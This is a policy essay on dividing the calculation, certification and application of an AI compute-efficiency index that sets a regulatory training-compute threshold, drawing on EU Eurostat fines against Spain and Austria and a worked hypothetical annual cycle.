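| | Spain, for Valencia | Austria, for Salzburg |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported amount | €1,893 million of deficit | €1,192 million of debt |
| Starting fine | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
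| Final fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
| Eurostat learned of the problem | May 2012 | October 2013 |
| Council imposed the fine | July 2015 | May 2018 |

The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2015) cut the starting fine by 80 percent, partly because Spain had cooperated. For Austria, the Commission recommended a fine of €29.8 million, which the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018) reduced by another tenth without giving a separate reason. The final fines were 1 percent of the misreported amount for Spain and 2.25 percent for Austria, and came three to five years after Eurostat learned of the problems. An AI developer might willingly pay a fine of that size to break the law for that long.

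The everyday checks have worked better than the fines, though not as well as the rules suggest. From 2008 to 2014, Eurostat issued twelve reservations and amended data ten times. But the European Court of Auditors examined six countries and found that they had missed the deadline for about a third of the corrections Eurostat requested. The Court found no case in which Eurostat had counted the delays against the data. Routine visits lasted less than two days on average, and the reports took between 9 and 52 weeks to appear. Against Eurostat's advice, France recorded a €1.6 billion payment for dismantling nuclear facilities in a way that improved its deficit figure, but Eurostat issued no reservation.

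Eurostat issued no reservations and made no amendments in 2025, and it reported none in April 2026. The data may have improved, as the Commission says. But the auditors found that Eurostat had no written criteria for issuing a reservation, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the data were good or the checks were lenient. A certifier of an efficiency index should have to publish its criteria in advance.

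The weakest part of the system is the last step, in which the Council applies the figures. It moved France's deadline for correcting its deficit from 2012 to 2013, then to 2015 and 2017. When the auditors reported in 2016, the Council had never fined any country for the deficit itself. Ministers who expect to need leniency later have little reason to punish one another. Separating measurement from application meant that Eurostat did not have to make those decisions, but it could not make the Council act on the figures.

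Spain challenged its fine because three of the four people on the investigating team had taken part in Eurostat's earlier visits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017) rejected this argument because the visits and the investigation had different purposes and the commissioners controlled the investigation. But it held that when several institutions share a procedure, each must be impartial, and one institution's bias can invalidate another's decision. In the EU, a conflict of interest at a research group could therefore give a developer grounds to challenge a threshold set by the regulator.

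### A hypothetical annual cycle

In a hypothetical cycle, the threshold starts at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the law's original threshold of 10^26 divided by last year's index of 3. A statistical agency collects the data, an AI institute and two research groups compute the index separately, a five-member panel certifies it, and the AI regulator applies it.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they hand over | Who sees confidential records |
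|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Developers | Sworn returns for the previous calendar year | The statistical agency |
| 1 March | Statistical agency | A checked set of data, held in its secure enclave | The agency and the three teams |
| 1 April | Institute and two research groups | Sealed estimates, with code and reasons | The three teams, inside the enclave |
| 1 May | Certifying panel | A certified index, published to everyone at once | Panel members, only for disputed models |
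| 31 May | Regulator | A new threshold, in force from 1 June | Nobody at the regulator |

In February, the agency notices that one developer's chip records imply twice the training compute it reported. The developer admits that it left out a stage of reinforcement learning and files a correction. The three teams then apply the method set by law, without seeing one another's work, and submit estimates of 8.4, 9.0 and 10.1.

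The panel may send back an estimate that contains a demonstrable mistake, and it may attach a reservation, but it may not propose a number of its own. Here the highest estimate is only 1.2 times the lowest, so the panel certifies the median, 9.0. The regulator, which never sees the returns, divides 10^26 by 9 and lowers the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A minister who influenced one of the three teams could lower the index from 9.0 to 8.4 at most. Corrupting the data could do more damage, because all three teams use the same returns. The errors in Valencia and Salzburg began in regional offices, before the national statisticians compiled the figures. Most of the money for audits should therefore go to the statistical agency. The teams should also compare its data with public evidence and report anything suspicious to the panel.

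### Rules for deadlock and missing publication

Suppose the next year's cycle fails. The law could keep the old threshold of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or apply a preset reduction, such as halving it to 5.6 × 10^24. It could also extend the last trend and assume the index, which tripled from 3 to 9, triples again to 27. The threshold would then fall to 3.7 × 10^24.

People have a reason to obstruct the index whenever they prefer the default threshold to the one they expect the index to produce. If the default is to keep the old threshold, anyone who wants fewer models covered benefits from obstruction. If the default is to halve the threshold, they benefit only if the index was about to more than double, and if it is to follow the trend, only if the index was about to more than triple. In a year of slow progress, obstruction under the last two defaults instead benefits people who want more models covered,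 including large developers with smaller rivals.

| What goes wrong | Who gains if the old threshold stays | Who gains if it halves | Who gains if it follows the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses data | A refuser with a model just below the old threshold | A refuser whose data would more than double the index | A refuser whose data would more than triple it |
| Estimates differ threefold | Anyone who can persuade one team to submit an extreme figure | In a slow year, a large developer that wants rivals covered | The same developer, by a wider margin |
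| The government dismisses the panel's chair | A government protecting its companies | The same government, in a fast year | In a slow year, a government that wants tighter rules |
| Nobody publishes an index | A ministry or regulator that wants less work | Developers, in a fast year | Developers who know that progress has sped up sharply |

No single default works for all four failures, because different people can cause them. The rules below are proposals.

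A developer that refuses to provide data should bear the consequences itself. The law could cover all its new models above 10^24 FLOP until it files a return. Meanwhile, the three teams would assume the highest efficiency gain for that company that outside evidence supports. Halving the threshold for everyone would punish competitors that had filed on time. A large developer whose models were already covered might even withhold data to bring smaller companies under the law.

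If the estimates are far apart, the panel should have 30 days to look for a mistake, after which the median should take effect with a reservation attached. If the teams submitted 9, 12 and 27, for example, the index would be 12. If the middle team dropped out, the panel could use the geometric mean of the other two, √(9 × 27), or about 15.6, which differs from each by a factor of 1.7. But if the lower team then submitted 4.5 instead of 9, the index would fall to 11. A system with only two teams is therefore much easier to manipulate, so a replacement team should be ready to step in. The median would also take effect if the panel's members could not agree by the deadline.

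If the government dismisses the chair, a successor it did not choose needs to take over immediately. The panel could elect a deputy at the start of each year, and any three members could certify a value. If the government's dismissals left fewer than three members, the statistical agency would publish the teams' estimates on the original date and send the median to the regulator. The government could still tell the regulator to ignore the median, but it would have to do so in public.

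If nobody publishes anything, because of a shutdown or a budget cut, the old threshold could stay for 60 days, which is too short for a large error to build up at threefold progress. After that, the law would extend the trend:

default index = last index × average yearly growth over the last three cycles

Averaging would stop one unusual year from determining the result, and a late official value would replace the default as soon as it appeared. If the legislature wrote this arithmetic into the law, no minister could freeze the threshold by cutting the custodian's budget. The default would still be a poor substitute for measurement. If the law assumed threefold progress and methods improved 16×, the threshold would be more than five times too high after one missed cycle. If they improved only 1.5×, it would be half what it should be. After two missed cycles, the default should expire and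 the regulator should have to set a threshold through its normal procedure.

### When one custodian would do better

Dividing the work costs more. If an experiment using 10^24 FLOP costs $1.8 million, having three teams each run it costs $5.4 million. That is affordable, but dividing the work would also spread a small pool of independent specialists across the three teams and a panel.

Delay is a stronger objection. In the hypothetical cycle, the new threshold takes effect five months after the period it measures. If progress is threefold a year, the threshold is 1.6 times too high when it takes effect and 4.7 times too high just before the next update. A single custodian that finished in two months would start with a threshold only 1.2 times too high. A divided system could publish provisional values every quarter and do the full reconciliation once a year, but the provisional values would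 take legal effect with less scrutiny.

Two cases from the euro area also give some support to the complaint about blurred responsibility. Valencia's court of auditors pointed out irregularities in the regional accounts every year, but the regional audit office kept approving the accounts. Austria's statistical office knew by December 2012 that Salzburg might have misreported its accounts, but did not tell Eurostat until the following October. Adding more bodies helps little if each can leave a problem to the next. A law dividing the work should require a named official at each body to sign that body's part, and anyone who finds a serious error to tell the panel within days.

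A single custodian would be better if the index only advised a legislature, because a wrong value would not immediately change anyone's duties. It would also suit a small country with few specialists, or a method so settled that separate teams nearly always agreed. In those cases, a statistical agency could collect the data and compute the index, and an outside team could repeat the calculation once a year.

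The case for dividing the work is much stronger when the index has direct legal force, but it doesn't require five separate bodies. It is most important to separate the people who calculate the index from the people who apply it. A government that could afford only one more safeguard should pay for a second team with access to the real records.
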